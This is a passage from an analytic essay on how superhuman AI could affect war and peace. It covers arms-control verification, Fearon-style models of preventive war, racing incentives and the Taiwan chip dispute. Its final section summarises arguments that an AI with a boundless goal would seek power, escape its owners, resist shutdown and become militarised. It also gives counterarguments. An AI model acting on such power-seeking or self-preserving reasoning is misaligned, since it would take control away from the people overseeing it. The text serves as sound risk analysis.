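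Layers of defence also fail if an attacker needs to win in only one field. An AI that could design a sufficiently deadly disease would not have to defeat the world's cybersecurity too. Steven Byrnes's 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* discusses this problem. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the worry that AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping states or smaller groups invent new biological weapons. Byrnes also considers existing nuclear weapons. An AI would only have to get somebody to fire them, so a defence would have to cover human decisions as well as machines.

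PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* argues that biology favours the attacker because a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, adds that nobody can prepare for weapons that only a superintelligence could imagine. The first point applies less to software, because a fix can spread as fast as the attack if owners install it promptly. Defence may therefore work quite well in some fields and badly in others, which would still be dangerous if a single failure could be catastrophic.

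The law would restrain defenders more than attackers. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, a rogue AI could take over other people's servers, steal money and hire helpers with it. A defensive AI would need a computer owner's permission or police powers to intervene. If the dangerous AI broke no law until it was too strong to stop, the defenders would have no legal grounds to act in time. Defenders would also have some advantages, such as public trust and help from the authorities. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but those powers might threaten citizens.

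Defensive technology could be most useful in the early years of the transition. A commenter on the Observatory's post argues that it would work against AGI but not against an AI that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level, so it would provide months or years of extra safety. That time could be valuable if people used it well. This defence depends on defenders having AI they can trust and using it in every critical field before someone loses control of an AI of similar ability.

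### Fewer misjudgements

Some wars begin because one government misjudges what another can do or will tolerate, and better AI might prevent some of those mistakes. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AGI could be less affected than people by emotion and cognitive limits. A government considering a blockade could ask an AI how the blockade would affect politics in the other country, what its own allies would do, and which responses would be hardest to stop. Human staffs already try to answer such questions, but a superhuman AI could consider far more possibilities in the time available.

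The advice would have to be good in a crisis, when it matters most. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed its opponents were purely rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An AI also learns partly from human records and can pick up the prejudices in them. Developers may be able to solve both problems, but a government could not easily tell from peacetime exercises whether they had.

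Governments could also misjudge the military value of AI, which has no good measure, whereas aircraft and missiles are fairly easy to count. Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems, so that both sides expected to win. Better analysis makes war less likely only if it removes more uncertainty about the enemy than the new weapons add. It would help most with questions such as how a foreign public would react to sanctions, and least with predicting whose AI would win.

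### Monitoring agreements

AI could help to check compliance with arms agreements, including any replacement for New START. That treaty, the last to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The two countries now have no treaty limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia had already suspended its participation in New START, and it opposes intrusive inspections.

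Satellites could do part of the inspectors' work. Shortly before the treaty expired, Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed that each country open its missile silos as the other's satellites pass overhead, and uncover the tops of selected missiles so that analysts can count the warheads. AI would help identify and count bombers, and would compare radar images over time to find disturbed ground near weapons stores. A layer of sand or a few chains across the road there would make passing trucks easier to see. The United States and the Soviet Union managed without inspectors under SALT II, which the American Senate never ratified. Both observed its limits until 1986 and used satellites and other intelligence to check each other's compliance.

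Morić and Korda note that a satellite can't distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, so the count gives only a maximum. The count would probably miss cheating that involved just a few weapons, although large-scale cheating would be difficult. Nearly all of this also requires the other country to open the doors. Better AI would extract more information from the images, but it would not by itself make a government willing to cooperate.

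AI can help people to hide weapons as well as to find them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this contest for countries that might secretly try to build their first nuclear weapon. They give the ability to hide such a programme a score P, which starts at 20, and the world's ability to detect it a score D, which starts at 50. The chance of detection depends on the gap between them:

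chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(κ × (P − D)))

The constant κ sets how sharply the chance of detection changes with the gap between D and P. Detection is nearly certain when D is far ahead, but the chance falls to 10% when P is far ahead. AI and other technologies push P up along a smooth curve towards a ceiling of 120, while D rises in steps as governments pay for upgrades. The model assumes one secret attempt every twenty years on average. Allison and Herzog compare two modest upgrades, like those of recent decades, with an expensive programme of three large upgrades in years one, three and six. The expensive programme also raises κ from 0.4 to 0.6.

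| Time for technologies that help concealment to double | Undetected attempts expected in ten years, modest upgrades | The same, large early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The large programme nearly removes the danger if AI progress is slow but achieves almost nothing if it is fast. In the fast case, concealment overtakes detection in Allison and Herzog's equations after about thirteen months with modest upgrades and about seventeen months with large ones. Most of the expensive equipment arrives after that. If countries notice that they are unlikely to be caught and try more often, the danger grows further, and Allison and Herzog expect 1.44 undetected attempts with modest upgrades and 0.90 with large ones.

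Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, and its gloomy result comes largely from its assumptions. Concealment can rise to 120, but even the large programme raises detection only to 82. This is because AI improves concealment continuously but detection only at each upgrade. They assume this difference because companies improve general-purpose AI for profit, whereas inspection agencies can take years to adopt a promising tool, delayed by bureaucracy, technical checks and governments' concerns about sovereignty. If inspectors received the best AI as soon as anyone else, detection might keep up. AI can be a good monitor only under that condition, which depends more on budgets and politics than on technology.

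AI itself would be harder to monitor than missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable instrument can reveal in advance that an AI will do harm. Superhuman AI could therefore help enforce limits on nuclear weapons and still leave the most important new weapon, the AI itself, without a reliable check.

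### Binding promises

Monitoring shows whether a government is keeping its word, but rivals also need to know that it will continue to do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could make promises more credible. An agent can carry out an agreement with complicated conditions, including cases that a short written contract would leave open. It could also be built to erase any private information it receives. Such an AI might inspect a secret factory, answer the one question both governments had agreed on, and erase everything else, so the owner would have less to fear from letting it in.

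Both governments would have to be sure that the AI had no hidden loyalty to either of them and would behave in a crisis as it had in tests. The AI would also need its own means of enforcement. If it controlled the electricity supply to large data centres and cut off whichever country cheated, that country could send soldiers to restore the supply, unless the AI or other states could stop them. A guarantor that no country could defeat would be close to Goertzel's Nanny, with the same problems of control.

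The ability to make binding promises also lets states make binding threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such threats could enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave nobody able to back down when the stakes are high. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. If two governments each delegated a threat to an AI they could not call off, and neither knew in time what the other had done, they might be unable to stop a war that both wanted to avoid.

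AI guarantees would help least when one state is set to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is the central case for the strategy of building a lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could promise not to exploit such an advantage. It finds that a credible promise would be difficult if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain the advantage and use it against them, though perhaps feasible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. Rivals of similar strength would find this easier because each could still punish the other for cheating. An AI guarantor between them would need to be open to examination by both sides and to have a safe way to withdraw from a threat.

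### Whether reaching AGI sooner would help

If AI could do all this for peace, it might be better to have it soon, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but not how close their rivals are. This uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, because a government that can't tell whether a new capability is for attack or defence will assume the worst. AI adds to the uncertainty because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing centres. The longer the period lasts, the more chances governments have to miscalculate.

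Kreps proposes using AGI, once it exists, as "cognitive infrastructure", a tool that forecasts how a crisis might develop and warns leaders about consequences they have missed. Governments and companies would run their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them and presenting results, since she considers a single system under the United Nations unrealistic. Kreps thinks AI's tendency towards uniformity, which critics complain about in writing and art, would be useful here because rival leaders who received similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

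Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, now put it much sooner. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Hurrying would bring a large benefit if it cut short twenty years of dangerous uncertainty, but much less if only a year or two remain, and the time lost for safety work may then matter more.

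Kreps also combines speed with openness, comparing fast development that rivals can observe with slow development in secret. The first looks safer, but slow development that rivals can observe might be safer still. To justify hurrying, she would have to show that speed makes openness more likely, and Brundage gives reasons to expect the reverse. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as AI becomes more capable. The volume's editors add that competitive pressure might make openness less likely even after AGI arrives.

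Kreps recognises that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and she thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy. She proposes small steps that others can check, such as tracking computing power and energy use. These would show roughly how much computing a country does but reveal much less about what its best model can do. Anthropic's redactions to the METR assessment suggest that this information is hard to get even from a willing company.

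Kreps's historical example raises a further doubt. She notes that deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. All of these came after the atomic bomb. Relations became steadier only as each side gained better intelligence and forces that could survive an attack. AGI might likewise begin a period of uncertainty instead of ending one, especially if an intelligence explosion followed and made each side's knowledge of the other out of date within weeks.

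Shared forecasts could also be wrong in the same way. Kreps accepts that AI errors might build up over a chain of decisions and cause an unintended escalation, and she wants armed forces to start testing the systems early and agree on what to do when they fail. But similar systems would be more likely to make the same mistake, and then neither government would have a different forecast that could reveal the error.

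Kreps's argument is strongest if both sides reach AGI at about the same time, can see that they have, and have good reason to trust its output. If only one side had it, that government might understand its rival much better than before, while the other would know even less about what it faced and have more reason to act before the gap grew.

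## The case for harm: war caused by shifting power

A government that expected a rival's superhuman military AI to leave it helpless would have a reason to fight before the AI existed, while the two sides were still roughly equal. It could do so even if it was wrong about the AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* says it is far from clear that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, but warns that adversaries who feared one might still go to war to prevent it.

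Writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on shifts in power, but a shift alone does not explain why the two sides fail to make a deal. The rising state does not want to fight while it is still weak, so it should be willing to concede a lot for peace.

### Why a deal is usually better than a war

The usual starting point is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, which imagines two people dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In general, suppose that state A would win a war with probability p, and that the fighting itself would leave A and B worse off by c(A) and c(B), measured as shares of what they are disputing. Both then prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c(A) and p +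 c(B) to war.

This assumes the states can divide what is in dispute. Fearon thinks they nearly always can, because they can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. World supremacy looks harder to share than territory, but Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. Two states could draw lots for such a prize if each trusted the other to accept the result.

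Rational governments may still fail to find a deal that is good for both sides if they misjudge each other's strength or resolve and have reasons to hide the truth about their own. They may also reject a deal they know is good because they expect the other side to break it later. Fearon traces preventive war to this lack of trust.

### A shift in power, in numbers

Suppose that two states divide a good worth 1 in every round, and that each values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now. Receiving the whole good in every round is then worth 10 in total, and receiving it from the next round onwards is worth 9 today. At present each would win a war with probability 0.5. The winner would keep the good for ever, but both sides would pay a cost in every round. One state is about to acquire a superhuman military AI, which will raise its chance of winning. The other, declining state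 can fight now:

value of war now = (0.5 − cost) × 10

Or it can stay at peace. The most the rising state can offer is the whole good today. It cannot bind itself for later rounds, when it will give the declining state only what that state could then get by fighting:

value of peace = 1 + 9 × (1 − rival's later chance of winning − cost)

If the amount in brackets is negative, it counts as zero, because the rising state cannot take more than the whole good.

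| Cost of war per round | Rival's later chance of winning | Value of peace | Value of war now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 2.35 | 2.0 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 2.0 | War |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Peace |

When the AI makes little difference, the declining state accepts a slightly worse future. When the AI makes a large difference, the declining state gets one good round and then nothing, and the rising state cannot pay it any more because it has already offered everything it has today. At a cost of 0.3, any jump in the rival's chance beyond about 0.59 is enough to make war the better choice. But if war costs more than 0.4 per round, the declining state should keep the peace however large the jump. (Fearon's own formula has no floor at zero and would predict war even at 0.45.)

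The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the cost is 0.3 and the rival's chance again rises to 0.95, but in nine steps of 0.05. The declining state now prefers peace in every round, because the rising state can compensate it for each small step before the next one comes. The same lead in AI might therefore be safe if it grew slowly but not if it came from an intelligence explosion.

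Fearon stresses that the declining state in the example fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Nobody misjudges anything or wants conquest for its own sake. Fearon finds something similar in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Austria could have done little about a broken promise once Russia was stronger. He does not think this fear alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and the fear made them more willing to risk war.

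Among other things, the example leaves out doubt about whether the shift will happen. If the AI fails, the odds of winning a war stay even. At a cost of 0.3, peace is then worth 2.8 to the declining state if the AI fails and 1.0 if it works, so war is the better choice only if that state thinks the AI has more than about a 44% chance of working. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists three things an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary was 70% sure of each, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance of all three at 34% and keep the peace. At 80% each, the combined chance would be 51%, and it would attack. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how modest reassurance could prevent an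 attack.

War in the example is also final, whereas an attack on data centres might only delay a rival by a year or two and leave it angrier. The example treats each state as one person, though a leader might start a war that served only his own hold on power. The rising state also can't limit its own strength in the example, though Fearon thinks it might want to. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the motive for preventive war. A state leading in AI could similarly share chips or models, provided it did so before the gap opened.

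### Why promises may not help

A state with a large lead might not be able to reassure its rivals by promising to leave them alone. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia, for example. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives reasons for doubt that go beyond ordinary distrust. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks severe today could be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer. Other states can normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they may not get the chance after a decisive victory. American voters might also not mind their president breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it.

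The people who made the promise could also leave office, or change their minds once they had the power to break it. No president has had a decisive strategic advantage over every other country, so presidents' past behavior gives a rival little evidence of how a president would act with one.

Rivals might also hold the US government responsible for AI systems it does not own. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of DeepMind, the company that built the Go program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way will want limits on American companies as well as on the Pentagon.

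An essay on LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem especially severe. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. Its two possible remedies are much better lie detectors and an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. A lie detector could reveal only the current leader's intentions, and the next leader may want something different. An AI that refused would be more useful than a lie detector, provided rivals could check that it would refuse and that its owners could not retrain it.

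### When both sides expect to win

Misjudgement can cause a war even if power is not shifting. In Fearon's example of the $100, suppose each person is certain of winning. Each then expects a fight to be worth $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Fearon points out that such a mistake is not enough to explain a war between rational governments, because they could compare what they know. But each has a reason to mislead the other. It may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide a capability that would stop working if the enemy knew about it.

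AI is easy to misjudge because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can simply count it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that the problem will get worse as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. A government might not even know how well its own military AI would perform, since it could not rehearse a war between great powers.

An advantage to attacking first would further narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. If the attacker in the $100 example wins four times in five, attacking first is worth $60 to each person. Each would then need at least $60 to have no reason to attack, and $100 can't be split that way. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars by itself, and notes that European leaders in 1914 had lived for years with the same military technology without fighting. He thinks it makes other disputes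 harder to settle. Secret access to an enemy's networks might create such an advantage, especially if the enemy could cut off that access at any time.

Kreps recommends openness as a remedy for misjudgement, but openness can also make a preventive war more likely. In the worked example, both states know the odds exactly, and the declining state attacks because it knows them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that shared knowledge of AI capabilities would probably reduce the danger, but that a country might become more worried once it learned how far its rival had got. Openness is safest when it reveals a small or slow shift in power.

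### The Manhattan Trap

One argument against trying to win the AI race is that doing so could provoke a preventive war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses proposals for an American superintelligence programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AGI.

Katzke and Futerman begin with the assumptions that would justify such a race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable. They also assume that governments care about their survival and understand what superintelligence would do, since otherwise they would not be racing. If all this is true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it succeeded.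 They might consider a limited attack with conventional or cyber weapons less dangerous than waiting.

The United States could avoid this only under conditions that Katzke and Futerman find unlikely or unattractive. Its rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide the project, but energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might hold back because they still expected to win, but the race would then be very close, leaving none of the extra time for safety that supporters of a lead want.

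The United States gains little by racing if China can steal the results, but China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal them. Tight security could also confine the project to a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who expects both a decisive advantage and a rival that understands what is coming. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it is a weaker objection to people who want a more modest technological lead. They argue that anyone who uses their assumptions about superintelligence to justify a race must also accept the risk of war, but they do not argue that the assumptions are true. As evidence that states might go to war, they cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game shows that players found war a plausible choice, but they did not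 face the destruction that a real war could bring.

Katzke and Futerman still think that governments could agree not to race. They argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore needs enough confidence that the other is holding back, which Katzke and Futerman would provide through verification.

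Their numbers make cooperation look easy, because a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is this low largely because they value winning the race alone at only 2. A government that valued it at 9 would need to be more than 50% confident that the other side would hold back, and one that valued it above 10 would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. A study that RAND summarises in a newsletter finds that the race to AGI could indeed be a prisoner's dilemma.

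Even governments that expect everyone to lose might race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models what it calls a "suicide region", in which a state expects to lose by deploying AGI but to lose more if its rival deploys first. If going first is worth −2 and going second −3, for example, a state that expects its rival to move will move first. The paper argues that a voluntary pause is unlikely to work because it would not change these payoffs. Verification is enough to prevent a race if both governments prefer that neither races. A government that believes it could control superintelligence and win would also need to expect a penalty for cheating.

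### Whether peace exists and whether leaders would find it

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the risk of nuclear war to rise as AI takes over scientific research. He separates cases where no stable peace is possible from cases where leaders fail to reach one that is. Peace might become impossible if states lost their second-strike capability, or if one country was about to outmatch everyone else and could not promise to leave them any power. Leaders might miss a possible peace because they misread their position and held out for better terms, or because the arrangement was too unfamiliar for them to trust in time.

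Cotton-Barratt also gives a reason to worry even without knowing how AI would change the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the annual risk is as likely to fall tenfold as to rise tenfold. If it were 0.1% today (an illustrative figure), it would become either 0.01% or 1%. The average of these is about 0.5%, five times today's risk. The possible fall therefore would not offset the possible rise, though this result depends on treating the two as equally likely.

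He thinks it would be easier to help leaders find a peaceful arrangement than to create one where none exists. Researchers could make sure decision-makers on all sides understand the situation, promote arrangements that benefit everyone, and seek meaningful commitments to share the power that AI brings. The last proposal directly addresses the commitment problem, but a commitment to share power later is as hard to enforce as any other promise by a rising state. Such a commitment would be more convincing if the sharing started while the countries were still roughly equal.

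The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, however, concludes that AGI would not greatly increase the probability of conflict if it did what its owners wanted. The essay considers a leading country, the Hegemon, and a Challenger, both trying to develop such AGI. It concedes that AGI might make war look cheaper, since copying software costs nothing and leaders might expect the fighting to stay in cyberspace. It also concedes that agreements would be hard to enforce if neither side could detect the other's AGI in its networks.

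The essay argues that if AGI improved itself very quickly, the winner's lead would be too large for anyone to resist. The Challenger would be too weak to strike if the Hegemon reached AGI first, and the Hegemon would fear nuclear retaliation if it attacked a Challenger that was about to reach AGI first. With slower progress, neither country would have enough of a lead to make an attack attractive, and AI might eventually strengthen defence more than attack. The essay also uses political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that arms races over quality are less likely to cause war than those over quantity, because a new invention can always upset the ranking.

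The argument about slow progress fits the worked example well, since small steps kept the peace there. The argument about fast progress is much weaker. It mostly applies to the world after one side has won, but the temptation to attack comes earlier. Before then, a Challenger with nuclear weapons would still be strong enough to strike, and the Hegemon would have to fear its retaliation. Huntington's point could also fail in an intelligence explosion, where one invention might lead to the next so quickly that the ranking never changed again.

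### Why a preventive attack may be unlikely

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) make the most careful case against expecting war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they compare three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion.

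In their framework, the risk of an attack depends on how leaders expect power to shift, whether an attack would stop the shift, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their finding that the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The risk is high only if all four factors favour an attack at once. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. If the leading country spreads its computing over many well-protected data centres, an attack is less likely to work.

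Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking a nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. Delaney also argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that what matters is the gap between the two countries' AI, not whether one has crossed a threshold. If China were a few months behind, it might have much less to fear than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

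Burdette and Demelash think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. That is plausible, because a country that already has AGI knows what it would lose and may have better means of attack. If they are right, the country in the lead could start a war, as could its frightened rivals. The nearest precedent is fairly reassuring. As The Metasophist recalls, some prominent thinkers, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and American leaders declined. But this is only one case, and nuclear weapons could not improve themselves, as AGI might.

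Some restraints on war depend on leaders' doubts about AI, and those doubts may not last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and think a country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it saw that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a policy exercise, participants received intelligence reports that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Those who thought being first would bring a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response, though that is still far from starting a war. Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash that teaching leaders how powerful AI could become might make them more likely to attack. This conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's advice to spread understanding, unless leaders learn about the dangers of war and of uncontrolled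 AI at the same time.

Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that nuclear deterrence fails once a government considers losing its sovereignty worse than nuclear war. The worked example, which valued total submission at zero, can show how strong that preference would have to be. Suppose the declining state instead valued submission at −0.2 per round, whether it submitted peacefully or after a defeat. At a war cost of 0.45, it would fight, because war would be worth −0.5 and peace −0.8. But nuclear war would cost far more. If it cost 1 per round, as much as the whole good is worth, the declining state would fight only if it valued submission below −1.5. Some governments might feel that strongly about survival, but to fight they would also have to be nearly certain that submission was coming.

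An all-out nuclear attack to stop an AI project therefore seems very unlikely. It is easier to imagine a state launching a smaller attack that it hoped to keep limited, because the consequences would seem less severe. Data centres are already targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rivals might also try sabotage, and some analysts hope the threat of sabotage would deter a dangerous race.

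### The Taiwan complication

A war over AI might begin over Taiwan rather than with an attack on either superpower. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. They think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

Taiwan makes bargaining harder because its chip factories are a source of power. Fearon describes a separate commitment problem in which a state that gives up strategically important territory to keep the peace also strengthens its rival, which can then demand more. If the United States accepted Chinese control of Taiwan, it might lose much of its chip supply as well as the dispute over sovereignty. If it kept that supply while export controls limited China's, Chinese leaders would have another reason to want the island.

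Taiwan also weakens one of the best arguments against preventive attack, because China could disrupt American AI by blockading the island, without bombing anything in the United States. Chinese leaders might hope that Washington would treat this as a regional dispute, although the United States could still decide to fight. A blockade would cut off new chips but leave those already in American data centres running, so it would do little against an intelligence explosion only months away. It would make more sense several years ahead, when leaders would be less sure that the AI was coming. But if the Chinese government already wanted Taiwan for other reasons, fear of American AI might only have to affect when it acted.

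## The case for harm: armed AI beyond human control or in few hands

Even if states never fought over superhuman military AI, it might stop obeying the people who built it, or obey a few of them so reliably that nobody else could ever remove them from power.

### How a benevolent AI could become a military one

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI could end up armed even if its makers gave it kind goals and no military purpose. They consider an AI whose goal covers the whole world and has no end date, such as protecting everyone alive. Its owners might switch it off, a government might seize it, or another laboratory might launch an AI with a different goal. The AI can be sure of achieving its goal only if it has power over everyone who could get in its way, so it plans to gain that power.

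To gain that power, an AI needs weapons in a broad sense. Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation to include any means of killing opponents or changing their will without negotiation, so hacking a rival laboratory would count. If an AI quietly disabled a country's nuclear weapons, that country would see this as an act of war even if nobody died.

The AI's good intentions might not restrain it much. If it expected its victory to benefit billions of people, it might judge some deaths acceptable. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the communists who excused millions of deaths for the sake of an ideal society that never arrived. The danger would be greatest early on, when the AI was short of time and still well below superintelligence, because crude and violent plans are easier to devise.

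Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that projects in which an AI and its owners seek dominance together would outpace the others. An AI that rebelled early would have to escape from its owners while rebuilding itself. Escape is easier for a small program focused on the outside world, whereas self-improvement takes a large one focused on itself. If the owners wanted the AI to gain power, it would not need to escape, and their engineers could restart it when an upgrade failed. The owners would most likely be armed forces or people with similar aims, and the AI could still turn on them after they had won.

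Finally, military work would distort the AI's values. An AI developed for fighting would be better at violence than at negotiation, so it would tend to use violence. It might also never disarm, because there would always be another possible enemy. The Soviet Union promised workers a better life but spent a huge share of its resources preparing for war.

Turchin and Denkenberger found an early version of this forecast in *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem. One character expects the nuclear arms race to reach a limit, after which only the brain of the command staff can be improved. Each superpower therefore builds a strategic computer. A chess machine that looks ten moves ahead always beats one that looks eight or nine ahead, so each side has to keep enlarging its computer. The computers need more and more information about society, and they begin to make decisions about matters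 such as steel production. If a parliament stopped to debate a computer's request for money, the other side could take the lead, so parliaments lose their say. People end up as pawns in a game between two machines, which the character thinks would be worse than nuclear war.

Lem expected governments to run this race, but private companies have led it so far. He was more accurate about parliaments, since some American politicians reject a moratorium on AI for much the same reason.

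### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that the AI would pursue its goal without limit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would be useful for many goals but denies that an AI would therefore seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI could likewise have several goals that limit one another. Training will probably leave some faults in those goals, but most would be harmless, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, and Thorstad argues that no known example of a faulty goal comes close to that.

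As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation but behave differently when it acts on its own.

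Thorstad's objection also applies less well to military AI. An army would train its AI to defeat enemies, and might remove some of the scruples he relies on if they got in the way. It could instead give the AI a limited task, such as defending one border for one year. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest building AIs that cannot adopt new subgoals, but warn that a rival could gain an advantage by ignoring the restriction.

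An arms race between AIs also requires several rivals of similar strength. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if a thousand teams each succeeded at a random time in the same year, the second AI would arrive about eight hours after the first. But they acknowledge that most AI teams are not trying to build AGI. With only five serious teams, the average gap would be two months, which might be enough for the first AI to pull far ahead during an intelligence explosion. Bostrom expects such a gap to grow, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that it could shrink because intelligence becomes harder to improve. If the gap grew, the leading AI would need fewer weapons, but whoever controlled it, or the AI itself if nobody did, might have a decisive strategic advantage.

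The claim about distorted values has the least support. It relies on comparisons with human institutions, such as arms industries that lobby for military action. People in those institutions have careers and profits to protect, interests that software need not have. Bostrom expects an advanced AI to protect its goals from change.

An AI could keep its original goal and still never pursue it, because it was always preparing for the next enemy. Rendall and colleagues add that AIs that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. Competition could therefore leave the most warlike systems in charge even if no system's values changed.

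### How racing erodes safety

Careful development could prevent some of these failures, but competitors may think they don't have time for it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

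The parameter μ sets how much skill matters. When μ is low, a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much they mind losing. A team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it wins, which happens one time in n, its chance of causing a disaster is also higher by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

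s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team can fix this alone, because a team that took full precautions while its rival stayed at 0.5 would win only one race in eight.

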